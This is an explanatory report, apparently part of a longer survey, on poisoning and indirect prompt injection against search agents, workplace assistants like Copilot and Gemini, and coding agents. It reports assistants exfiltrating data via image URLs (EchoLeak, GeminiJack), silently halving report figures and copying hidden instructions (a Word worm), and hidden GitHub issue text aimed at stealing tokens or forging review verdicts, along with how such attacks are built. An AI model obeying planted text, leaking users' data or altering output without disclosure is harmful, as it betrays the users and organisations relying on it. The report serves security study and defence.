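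Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5 percent) and named the fake compound in 46 reports (10 percent). The exposure rate was about a third of the rate in the main test, because the questions were more varied and no single page came up for most of them. When Co-STORM did receive the text, it repeated the name 46.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as in the main test. So the variety of the questions protected users, but the model's judgement added little protection, even when the subject was an unknown drug.

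One in ten is still a lot for a claim about something people might inject. But the figure may not apply to other questions about medicine. These questions came from Reddit posts, so a search engine may be more likely to return Reddit pages for them. In the main test, general questions about weight-loss supplements never led any of the three agents to the altered page.

### Newer models and single pages

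GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the reports. Nobody has published results from the WARP experiment with a current model, but three other studies from 2026 tested newer models with false product recommendations. They suggest that a single planted page now has less effect on many models, but that several pages that seem to agree are still effective.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, gave 12 models a fixed set of ten search results for each of 225 consumer products and replaced a real brand in the results with an invented one. Most of the tests were in Chinese. When they altered only the first result, the invented brand appeared in 2 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the model. When the same page was anywhere from second to tenth place, the brand appeared in 1 to 4 percent. When they altered the top three results, it appeared in 13 to 74 percent.

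Needing a page to rank first makes the attack harder, but editable pages are most common in that position. Luo and Chen found that forums, blogs and similar sites supplied 52.4 percent of the first-place results for their questions and about a quarter or less at each lower rank. An attacker can therefore edit a page that already ranks first, which is also the idea behind WARP. The results also varied across products in a similar way to WARP's. With three altered pages, the models recommended fake brands in 82 percent of cases for dining and 23 percent for phones and computers, where the models have strong knowledge of the real brands.

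Someone who can only post a comment can't replace a brand name throughout a page. Luo and Chen also tried adding a promotional paragraph to otherwise unchanged pages, which is closer to a forum reply. This was the weakest of their three methods on average, apparently because the real brands elsewhere on the page still influenced the model's answers in their favour.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that ran their own searches on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with fabricated pages inserted into the results. When a single page posed as an institution, the models recommended its product in 14.2 percent of cases on average. The rate rose to 24.8 percent with three pages that seemed to agree independently, and to 37.2 percent with three that cited one another. Success increased with the number of different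 sources, but not with repetition of the same source.

One of their tests put the false claim only in the snippet and kept the page neutral, and the attack succeeded in 1.2 percent of cases. This result is relevant to the snippet version of WARP, whose agents received only the snippet in the main test. A newer agent that also receives the page's text might notice that the claim is missing from it, although a real forum comment would also be on the page.

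The two studies differ on which models are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it named the fake brand in about half of the cases when Luo and Chen altered three pages. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst record of 13 models in one study and the best of 12 in the other. The studies also differ on rank, which made almost no difference to Chen and colleagues' agents. The tests used different languages, subjects and types of false page, and only Chen and colleagues allowed the model to search again. A good score in one of these tests is poor evidence that a model will resist a different attack.

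Stronger models that can search repeatedly are still vulnerable to a coordinated campaign. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 770 planted pages into a collection of 72,039 ordinary ones and let ten agents search it and open pages for up to ten rounds. In runs where the agent came across a fake brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 30 to 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 33 to 48 percent, depending on how elaborate the false evidence was. These rates are close to WARP's conditional mention rates, but they took many planted pages to produce.

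*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, offers similar evidence. It describes work on an attack called Breadcrumbing, which found that modern search agents follow up and cross-check what they read, often diluting the effect of a single injected page. The attack did significantly better when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support each other. One edit to a page that recurs in a very large share of an agent's searches would give an attacker part of that advantage. But the agent would see the same page each time, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating one source adds nothing.

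### What commercial products cite

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research because both systems search from the companies' own servers, and the researchers were not willing to post false claims on the live web. Instead, they put the same 176 questions to both products and examined the citations. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1 percent) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4 percent). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for at least two questions in a cluster, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times.

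These are minimum figures for what the products read, since a system can use a page without citing it. Citations alone also don't show how either product would treat a planted sentence. Gemini may read a lot of Reddit and still be hard to mislead.

Two studies of political questions examined citations more closely. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, proposed a scale that they call the content-injection barrier. It grades each cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there:

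- Primary sources are the official websites of the party that the question is about.
- Opponent sources are the websites of rival parties.
- Low-barrier sources are platforms and self-owned sites, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, where people publish freely.
- Medium-barrier sources are news media and companies, which have some editorial process.
- High-barrier sources are academic and government sites.

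Two AI models sorted the publishers into categories, and the researchers decided the cases on which the models disagreed. In September 2025, the researchers put 280 questions about Japanese and American parties to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0, all with web search. They asked each model every question five times, which gave 4,200 answers. Gemini relied most on low-barrier sources, which made up 30.9 percent of its citations on American politics and 19.9 percent on Japanese politics. GPT-5's figure for Japanese politics was 7.2 percent.

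Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, repeated the exercise in May 2026 with new questions and a newer Gemini model, Flash 2.5, and collected 3,861 answers. GPT-5 now cited almost no low-barrier sources, at most 0.1 percent in either country. It mainly cited the parties' own sites, which supplied 67.2 percent of its citations on American politics and 83.1 percent on Japanese politics. Medium-barrier sources made up 59.3 percent of Claude's citations on American politics. Gemini again had the largest low-barrier share, at 12.9 percent for the United States and 17.2 percent for Japan.

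Gemini's American figure fell by more than half between the two studies, but the questions and the model version had also changed, so the drop isn't good evidence that the product became safer. The difference between companies is more convincing because it held for both consumer and political questions, with different researchers and products. In 2026, OpenAI's systems cited hardly any easily edited pages, while Google's cited them in more than a tenth of cases. An attacker who edits a Reddit thread therefore seems more likely to show up in Gemini's answers than in OpenAI's. However, avoiding such pages also shuts out genuine community advice.

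Citations may also overstate how much these pages influence answers. In the 2025 study, Mochizuki and colleagues compared each answer's sentences with those of its sources and found that answers tended to follow low-barrier sources less closely than primary or high-barrier ones. In the later study, low-barrier sources accounted for 17.2 percent of Gemini's citations on Japanese politics but only 9.8 percent of the answer text that carried citations.

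In the 2026 study, Mochizuki and colleagues also gave the products three descriptions of the user: a person with no political knowledge, a well-informed conservative and a well-informed progressive. The mix of sources hardly changed. This fits WARP's finding about wording, since an attacker loses little by not knowing who is asking. The party being asked about mattered more. When GPT-5 answered questions about the Republican Party, the only American party the study classes as ruling, 10.3 percent of its citations went to the party's own sites, compared with 86.8 percent for the other four parties. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to poisoning. But much of the difference comes from citations to news media, where an outsider can't simply post a claim, and with only one American ruling party, the effect of being in power can't be separated from the effect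 of being large.

The scale also counts both websites that the attacker owns and forums and wikis that many people edit as low-barrier sources, so the low-barrier share overstates how much of an answer depends on editable shared sources. It treats all pages on a platform alike, however closely moderators watch them.

### From simulation to the live web

The WARP simulation left out moderation and indexing, so its mention rates are estimates for an edit that stays online and appears in the search index. The rates could be much lower on a real site, and Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker might have to keep reposting in a closely moderated forum.

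In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes adding a paragraph to the live Wikipedia article on the card game 6 Nimmt! The paragraph said that Stoner had won the game's world championship, which does not exist. It cited a website that Stoner had registered for about $12 and filled with an invented press release. When Stoner asked several chatbots who the champion was, more than one repeated the claim.

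This shows that an edit can get through the steps that the simulation left out, and that commercial assistants will repeat its claim. It is little evidence of how often that happens, because Stoner asked a few systems one question and picked a subject on which almost no other page could contradict the claim, unlike restaurants in Austin or antivirus software. Stoner had also written the claim in both a Wikipedia article and a separate website, so the models could find two sources that agreed, and the test was not strictly of one edit.

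## What changes when the source is a company's shared drive?

Unlike assistants that search the web, workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Google Workspace and Slack's assistant answer questions from an organisation's documents, emails, calendars and chat messages. They can draw on almost anything the person asking has permission to read, including colleagues' files and, in many companies, files and messages from outsiders.

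### Read access and write access

Companies protect their files mainly with permissions, which govern who may read each one. Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so a junior employee can't use it to open the board's papers. But a poisoned answer starts with somebody who can write. Let R(u) be the set of files and messages that user u may read, and W(f) the set of people who can write to item f. The people whose text can reach u's assistant are then

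I(u) = ⋃ W(f), taken over every item f in R(u)

A finance director may read confidential accounts that only three people can edit, a staff handbook that dozens can edit, and an inbox that anyone with an email address can write to. I(u) therefore includes everyone with an email address, even if the company has set every permission correctly. Any of them might influence what the assistant does with the accounts.

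Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. It holds one party's authority but acts on another's wishes. The assistant is allowed to open the accounts because it works for the director. The outsider isn't allowed to, but an instruction in the outsider's email can get the assistant to use its access on the outsider's behalf.

Some assistants keep their standing instructions in files. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, loads instructions for recurring jobs, called skills, from the user's personal storage on OneDrive. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which an attacker replaced one of these files. On its next run, the agent copied private data from the victim's Gmail account into a OneDrive folder that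 the attacker could read. The attacker never had access to the Gmail account, only to the OneDrive, and had gained that access through phishing rather than ordinary file sharing.

### A false sales report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what an employee with ordinary access rights could do to Copilot as it worked in 2024. They stored documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system for organisations, and asked Copilot questions about them. Their attacker can create and share files but cannot change anyone else's. In the paper's main example, a saleswoman shares a false report alongside the regional manager's real one to make an executive believe that jacket sales have collapsed.

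The false report was not enough by itself, because Copilot presented both reports and linked to each, which would have made the executive suspicious and identified the saleswoman. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that the false report took precedence over all other documents. Wherever they placed it in the report, Copilot stopped mentioning the real one. Other additions made Copilot leave out the link to its source or refuse to answer questions on the subject, even though the genuine report was still available.

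This resembles the CorruptRAG results, in which text that discredited the other passages worked better than a plain false claim. But RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly the attacks took effect, not how often they succeeded. The answers printed in the paper also combine the real report's revenue figures with the false report's percentage declines, so they may be illustrations rather than exact transcripts.

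With one planted file among 100 genuine documents on the subject, Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds. With five among 500, they changed after 336 seconds. Copilot kept repeating the false claims for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted the file, and for about 74 seconds when they removed the false text but kept the file. It kept using content from genuine files for longer, 164 seconds after the file was deleted and 183 seconds after the text was removed. A confidential file shared by mistake could therefore still turn up in an answer just after its owner deleted it.

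A window of about a minute gives an attacker little time, but the claim can last longer if the executive saves Copilot's answer in a new document. Copilot may later retrieve that document for somebody else, even after the saleswoman deletes the original.

### From one email to a data leak

The saleswoman was an insider. Two flaws that became public in 2025 required only an outsider: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the company Aim Security discovered, and GeminiJack in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which Noma Security discovered. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describe nearly the same chain of events:

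1. The outsider gets text containing an instruction into something that the assistant searches.
2. An employee later asks an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the outsider's text along with internal material.
3. The assistant follows the instruction, collects sensitive data and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

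The employee doesn't have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked data only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, five months after its discovery.

The table also includes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and an Outlook flaw reported in iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

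| Flaw | What an outsider needed | What researchers showed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | One email to an employee | Copilot sent internal data to an outside server | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search (2025) | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Gemini searched Gmail, Calendar and Docs and sent out what it found | Google changed how the products retrieve and index data, and separated the two |
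| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research connected to Gmail (2025) | One email to the user | The agent sent inbox data to an outside address | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
| Copilot in Outlook (2026) | An email | Copilot gave wrong meeting times, put internal material into replies to the attacker and reported a cyberattack that had not happened | Microsoft's fix works only if the customer turns on labelling of external senders |

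EchoLeak got past a classifier for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a browser rule that blocked unapproved sites. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers.

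Customers could not easily have checked such an assurance for ShadowLeak. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. It is also hard to judge how thorough Google's fix for GeminiJack was. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma wrote that the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but Noma's research lead said Google had not disclosed the technical details.

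SC Media lists two other flaws. One in Slack's assistant could have let an insider phish colleagues, and one in Gemini for Workspace made it pass on phishing links from documents or emails. An attack through Google Calendar used Gemini to control smart-home devices, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices*. Google has fixed that flaw too.

Blocking one way of sending data out does not block the others. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test on Copilot Cowork, which normally asks permission before it sends a message but did not ask when the recipient was the user. A planted instruction in a skill file made the agent send its own user a Teams message, and opening the message leaked download links to the user's files. The attack worked in all five trials, and it also worked when the researchers selected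 Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models available to the agent. The test revealed a specific gap in the approval rule, but five trials of one attack are too few to estimate a general success rate, and PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk.

### Instructions that copy themselves

In ConfusedPilot, the false figures outlasted the planted file only if a user saved them. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed an attack in which the assistant, rather than a user, makes the copy. Måløy's post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), on the blog En Klype Salt, describes the attack but omits the wording of the instructions.

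The attacker shares a Word document containing instructions hidden from human readers. An employee then uses it as source material for a report in Copilot for Word. In the demonstration, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the instructions, still hidden, into the finished report, without telling the user about either change. The same thing could then happen to another document drafted from that report, even without the original file. The employee doesn't have to choose the planted file, because Copilot may find it while searching OneDrive for relevant material.

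Deleting the original and refreshing the index no longer removes the instructions, because they are now in a new file with a colleague as its author. A defence that singles out text from external senders, such as the one for Outlook, would not cover that file.

Whether the copies would multiply depends on how people work. Suppose that employees use Copilot to draft an average of n documents from each infected one, and that Copilot copies the instructions in a share p of those drafts. Each infected document then produces

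n × p

new ones on average. Above 1, the number of infected documents tends to grow until somebody intervenes, and below 1 it dies out. A demonstration does not give either number. Most files probably never become source material for another document, but a market analysis or a quarterly report might feed many.

The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* notes that the attack cannot spread by itself, because each step needs another round of drafting or editing with Copilot. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* adds that Måløy did not show that just opening or sharing a file triggers the instructions, and that there is no public evidence of an attack on a real organisation. An earlier research demonstration, Morris II, had spread instructions between email assistants. Måløy's demonstration was among the first to spread them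 through ordinary documents in a widely used office suite.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing feature in early April blocked the original wording, but Måløy got a different wording through on 9 April. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

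Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Måløy's post on En Klype Salt reports that the attack still worked on publication day, 28 July, with all of Microsoft's changes in place. Both could be true if Microsoft meant the particular instructions that Måløy had sent in. The dated tests indicate that the weakness remained, and they are better evidence on that question than Microsoft's statement.

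### Layers of defence

Both vendors now assume that some planted instructions will get past their defences. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

The probabilistic defences act on the text. Spotlighting marks outside text, for example by placing a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. A classifier called Prompt Shields looks for known kinds of attack and can alert the company's security team. The deterministic defences limit the damage an attack can do. Administrators can keep sensitive files away from Copilot, Microsoft blocks known ways of sending data out through images and links, and some actions need the user's approval. Microsoft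 is also developing labels that restrict what an agent may do once it has read untrusted text.

Microsoft acknowledges that detecting every injection with certainty is an unsolved research problem. In *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, it advises customers to design systems expecting that some attacks will succeed. It also warns that the extra layers of defense can slow a system down and sometimes block legitimate work.

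Google takes a similar approach. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot "solve" this problem and move on. Google collects new attacks from its own testers and outside researchers, generates variants and uses these to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. It can update its rules on links, user confirmation and combinations of tools faster, since they need no retraining. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures. Google's agent platform for companies also checks each action an agent proposes against the user's intent. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes the design it uses.

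The guarantees mostly cover leaks and unwanted actions, and do much less to protect against wrong answers. When Copilot halves a figure in a report the user asked for, it sends nothing out and takes no action that looks out of place. That leaves the user to catch the error, and both Microsoft and Måløy advise people to review what Copilot produces. But to catch a halved figure, the user would have to compare the report with its sources, which is much of the work Copilot was supposed to save.

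A blanket ban on obeying retrieved text would also make the assistant less useful. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for a sales summary that follows the company's guide for such summaries. The assistant has to follow the guide's instructions, and offices have many documents like it.

### Fewer writers, more trust

Relatively few people can edit a company's drive, and their edits are usually recorded under their own names. Those records would have exposed the saleswoman in the first ConfusedPilot test. They are less useful when the text came in a stranger's email, or when Copilot itself wrote the instructions into a colleague's report. A single vendor can also repair the assistant for all its customers, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak without their having to do anything, whereas nobody could clean up every forum and wiki on the web at once.

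But the attacker has more to gain. A research agent that searches only public pages can be misled, but it has no payroll files to leak. The Next Web reports more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, and Copilot can typically read its user's email and files. Employees also have reason to trust an answer that cites an internal report. The public web might have dozens of pages about restaurants in Austin, but a company may have only one report on last quarter's jacket sales. If somebody changes that report, the assistant may find nothing that contradicts it.

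Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what a deceived assistant could leak or who could deceive it. PromptArmor mainly recommends removing excessive permissions, which limits only what could leak. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added an option after EchoLeak to keep external communications out of Copilot's answers in some situations. That reduces the number of people whose writing could deceive Copilot, but Copilot may then miss something relevant that a customer or supplier wrote.

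## What changes when the source is a code repository?

Strangers can contribute to a public code repository, as they can to a forum, and the assistant that reads it may have access to private information, as an office assistant may. A repository stores a software project's files and a record of every change to them. Hosting sites such as GitHub add issues, where people report problems, and pull requests, where people propose changes for the maintainers to accept. Coding assistants read all of this. Some only suggest code, while others, known as coding agents, also edit files, install software and run commands.

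### What coding assistants read

| Text | Who can usually write it | Whose assistants read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and test files | Maintainers; outsiders can propose changes | Those of people who work on the project or reuse its code |
| README, the project's introduction | Maintainers; outsiders can propose changes | Mainly visitors' |
| Issues, pull request descriptions and comments | On a public project, anyone with an account | Mainly the maintainers' |
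| Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Maintainers; outsiders can propose changes | Those of anyone who opens the project with an agent |
| Package documentation | The package's publisher | Those of developers who use the package |
| Documentation services and skill collections | The operator and whoever supplies the material | Those of anyone who connects the service or installs a skill |

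A package is software that other projects download and build on. A documentation service collects documentation for many packages and supplies passages to assistants on request. A skill collection offers ready-made instructions for recurring jobs.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that an attack in a README harms the project's visitors, while one in an issue harms the project itself. Anyone can attempt an attack through an issue, but a README attack usually needs a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. Many projects now run agents that label new issues, look for duplicates or review pull requests. These agents often hold an access token, a digital key that may let them change the repository.

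Instruction files reach the model most directly. According to *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), an agent loads such a file at the start of every session and treats it as the project's instructions. An attacker who changes one doesn't need it to rank highly in a search.

### Insecure code and malicious packages

An assistant that doesn't run anything can still do damage if a developer uses the bad code it suggests. Researchers have mostly studied this with retrieval-augmented code generation, which is RAG applied to a collection of code examples, often taken from public repositories.

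Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, filled a collection with the repaired versions of 12,053 flawed functions, added some of the flawed versions and tested four models. When the attacker knew what the developer would ask for and added one matching flawed example, about 48 percent of the code that CodeLlama wrote was vulnerable. When the attacker did not know, adding flawed code equal to 20 percent of the collection led to a rate of about 36 percent. The researchers chose a new example for each request in the first test, so the abstract's statement that a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48 percent of the generated code does not mean that one file could make half of all the code vulnerable.

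Some of that code would have been vulnerable anyway. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) measured how much. They took repaired functions from the same dataset and built one poisoned example for each of 85 programming tasks. In one example, they removed the check that keeps a download function from opening files outside its own folder. They also added comments claiming the code was safe. They then mixed the 85 examples into 12,053 clean entries.

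The system retrieved the matching example every time, and Code Llama reproduced the weakness in 79 of the 85 tasks. When the researchers replaced the poisoned examples with clean ones, the same weaknesses appeared in 25 tasks, so the poison added about 64 percentage points. The other two models, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, each reproduced the weakness in 68 tasks.

The false comments made little difference, since the attack on Code Llama still succeeded in 77 tasks without them. But in the experiments on factual questions, text that discredited competing sources worked much better than a plain false claim. A model may copy a code example that fits the task without comparing it with others.

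A defence called CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the model's input, reduced successful attacks from 79 to 60 for Code Llama and from 68 to 34 for Qwen. The attack also depends on the attacker predicting the task. Of 50 tasks the attacker had not planned for, the system retrieved poisoned code for eight, and six of those eight answers were vulnerable. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the code. When Gadey and colleagues had a smaller model judge the same Qwen answers, the measured success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent.

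It is much harder to get malicious code retrieved when it doesn't already fit the request. In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) tried to push such code up the rankings with invisible characters. When they altered only the code, it reached the top five results for at most 17 percent of requests and appeared in at most 8 percent of answers. When they altered the user's request as well, it reached the top five every time. But to alter requests, an attacker would have to control something like a website that rewrites people's prompts, not just edit a repository. Xu and colleagues therefore class RAG-Pull as an attack on retrieval and the studies of poisoned examples and documentation as poisoning.

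An attacker can also leave the code's logic alone and change which package it uses. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) poisoned programming documentation so that models would recommend a lookalike of a well-known package. In a real attack, the attacker would publish malicious software under the lookalike's name, and a developer who installed it would run the attacker's code. Each poisoned document contained text to raise its ranking and a comment recommending the lookalike. The researchers prepared the documents using one set of questions and tested them on another.

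The table shows how often the models' code imported the lookalike, in percent, for five of the packages.

| Real package | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 67.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| pandas (Python) | 36.0 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| numpy (Python) | 19.4 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| scraper (Rust) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 10.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

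The abstract reports success rates above 50 percent for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. For matplotlib, only GPT-4o-mini exceeded that rate, apart from the small model the researchers used to prepare the attack. Rates on the other five models ranged from 3 to 27 percent. Misspelled names generally succeeded less often than names that suggested a safer or newer version. A lookalike with "malware" in its name still succeeded 20 to 53 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and the other five models.

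The attack on matplotlib became more successful once the researchers poisoned more than 3 percent of the documents that mention the package, which was 0.01 percent of the whole collection. As with Wikipedia passages, the poisoned share of the relevant text mattered far more than the poisoned share of the total. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and real systems often re-sort search results in ways that the experiment did not include. Ye and colleagues also deceived two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Copilot, but give no success rates.

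Instruction files can lead to the same harm. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested planted text that makes agents name packages that do not exist, which an attacker could then register. Existing injection methods worked considerably less well in these files, partly because the files are long and the surrounding text dilutes the planted part. An automated search for better wording had consistently high success on three coding benchmarks and ten Python packages. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack with a different aim, poisoning a code collection to make the model use more energy.

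### Agents that hold credentials

A coding agent can do harm before the developer has looked at any code. Researchers showed this with an agent connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link assistants to outside services. The agent read a public issue containing a planted instruction and leaked data from private repositories. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) attributes the leak to an access token that covered every repository the developer had authorised and to the lack of a confirmation step before the agent read each file. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak even if the model had still followed the instruction.

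A token with narrow permissions doesn't protect secrets that the agent needs for its own work. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations in which researchers used only pull request titles and issue comments to extract credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents running in GitHub's automated workflows. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* describes a test of 314 malicious instructions placed in instruction files, which succeeded between 41 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the coding tool.

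The user's request also affects the risk. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious scripts in copies of 20 real projects and gave ordinary tasks to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4. An attack succeeded if a secret file's contents reached the researchers' server. In 1,920 runs, divided equally among four tasks, the success rates were:

- 45.5 percent when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests
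- 24.9 percent when the user asked it to install and build the project
- 14.8 percent when the user asked it to add a feature
- 8.6 percent when the user asked it to fix a bug

Running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it produced the fewest warnings. When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex explicit security rules, it warned users more often, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall, in many cases because the warning came after the script had run.

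A person who ran the same tests would have run the same script, so the study is better evidence that agents run code without checking it than that a planted sentence can persuade them. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could already change any file in the project.

Opening an issue requires no such access, and attackers have tried this on real projects. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. They found four more in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

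The attacks were rare but carefully targeted. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the tools or output fields of the project's own agent, so the attacker had evidently studied its configuration. Attackers tried to steal secrets in 19 cases, to make the agent do an unrelated job for them in 16, and to forge the agent's verdict in eight.

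An issue opened in July 2026 in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI looked like an ordinary bug report. The repository uses an agent to search for duplicate reports, and the issue contained hidden instructions for that agent to expose its access token. An issue in a Microsoft project contained a hidden claim that it had already passed review and an order for the agent to let it through. The owner of a small game project has an agent carry out players' requests, and one player asked for a new command that would secretly give that player a million points.

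Finding an instruction on GitHub doesn't show that any agent obeyed it, so Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The count of 43 is a minimum, because the search left out instructions in visible text and covered only part of GitHub's activity before June 2026. Some of the 43 may be security researchers' tests, since six sent data to services that researchers often use.

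Stripping all hidden comments would also break the systems that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden coordination messages in 178 projects, including messages that claim a task so that no other agent starts it. Leaving these messages in is risky because anyone who can comment can type the same message. Ten projects had messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, which an attacker might want to forge. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real messages, and they did not test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a message.

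### Forks, templates and generated code

Programmers often copy repositories, including any text an attacker has planted in them. A fork is a separate copy under another account, with its own README and instruction files. If the original project's maintainers remove a malicious line, it stays in the fork until the fork's owner merges the change. The four README attacks were two distinct attacks, each found in a repository and in a renamed copy of it.

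Text spreads faster through templates, which are standard forms that GitHub inserts into each new issue or pull request in many projects. Of the 13,141 items that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers marked as containing instructions for AI, 7,890 contained only template text. Most of the template instructions they describe are legitimate, such as a request that agents identify themselves. In a pull request they examined, an agent complied with one. A malicious line in a template could reach every later contributor's agent in the same way.

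If planted text leads a project to adopt a malicious package, everyone who installs the project may receive the package too, even if they never saw the text. Planted text can also contain instructions for agents to spread it. The screenpipe project has a hidden instruction for agents to put its promotional header on the files they create, even in other projects. An advertisement does little damage, but an attacker could use the same method to spread a harmful instruction.

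Generated code can spread a weakness without any instruction to copy it. If a developer accepts a flawed function and commits it to a public repository, somebody else may later add that repository to a code collection. The Copilot attack on Word documents spread in a similar way, but the planted text had to tell the assistant to copy that text. The model may also have rewritten the flawed function so much that a search for the original would miss it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gadey and colleagues followed the code beyond the first answer, so they do not show how often this happens.

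### How much code review helps

Code generally gets more checking than prose because maintainers review a change before they accept it, while on most wikis review happens afterwards. Automated tests often run on the proposed change, and the project's history shows who made it and lets maintainers undo it. These checks make it hard for a stranger to slip a malicious line into the source or instruction files of a well-run project. Most of the experiments didn't test these checks, because the researchers inserted the poison themselves.

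But tests mainly check whether code works. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* notes that a change can pass every test and still be vulnerable, and the poisoned examples from Gadey and colleagues were written to do what the developer asked for. Standard scanning tools don't reliably catch these problems either. Ye and colleagues ran three scanners on code generated from poisoned documentation for three packages, and the results did not differ significantly from those for code generated from clean documentation. In tests by Stambolic and colleagues, a Java scanner missed malicious code that the model had reproduced word for word.

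Issues and comments don't go through code review, and an agent may read them before any person does. An AI reviewer has to read a pull request to judge it, so malicious text in the request can influence the reviewer before anyone has approved it. Review therefore protects agents less as a project relies more on agents to do the reviewing.

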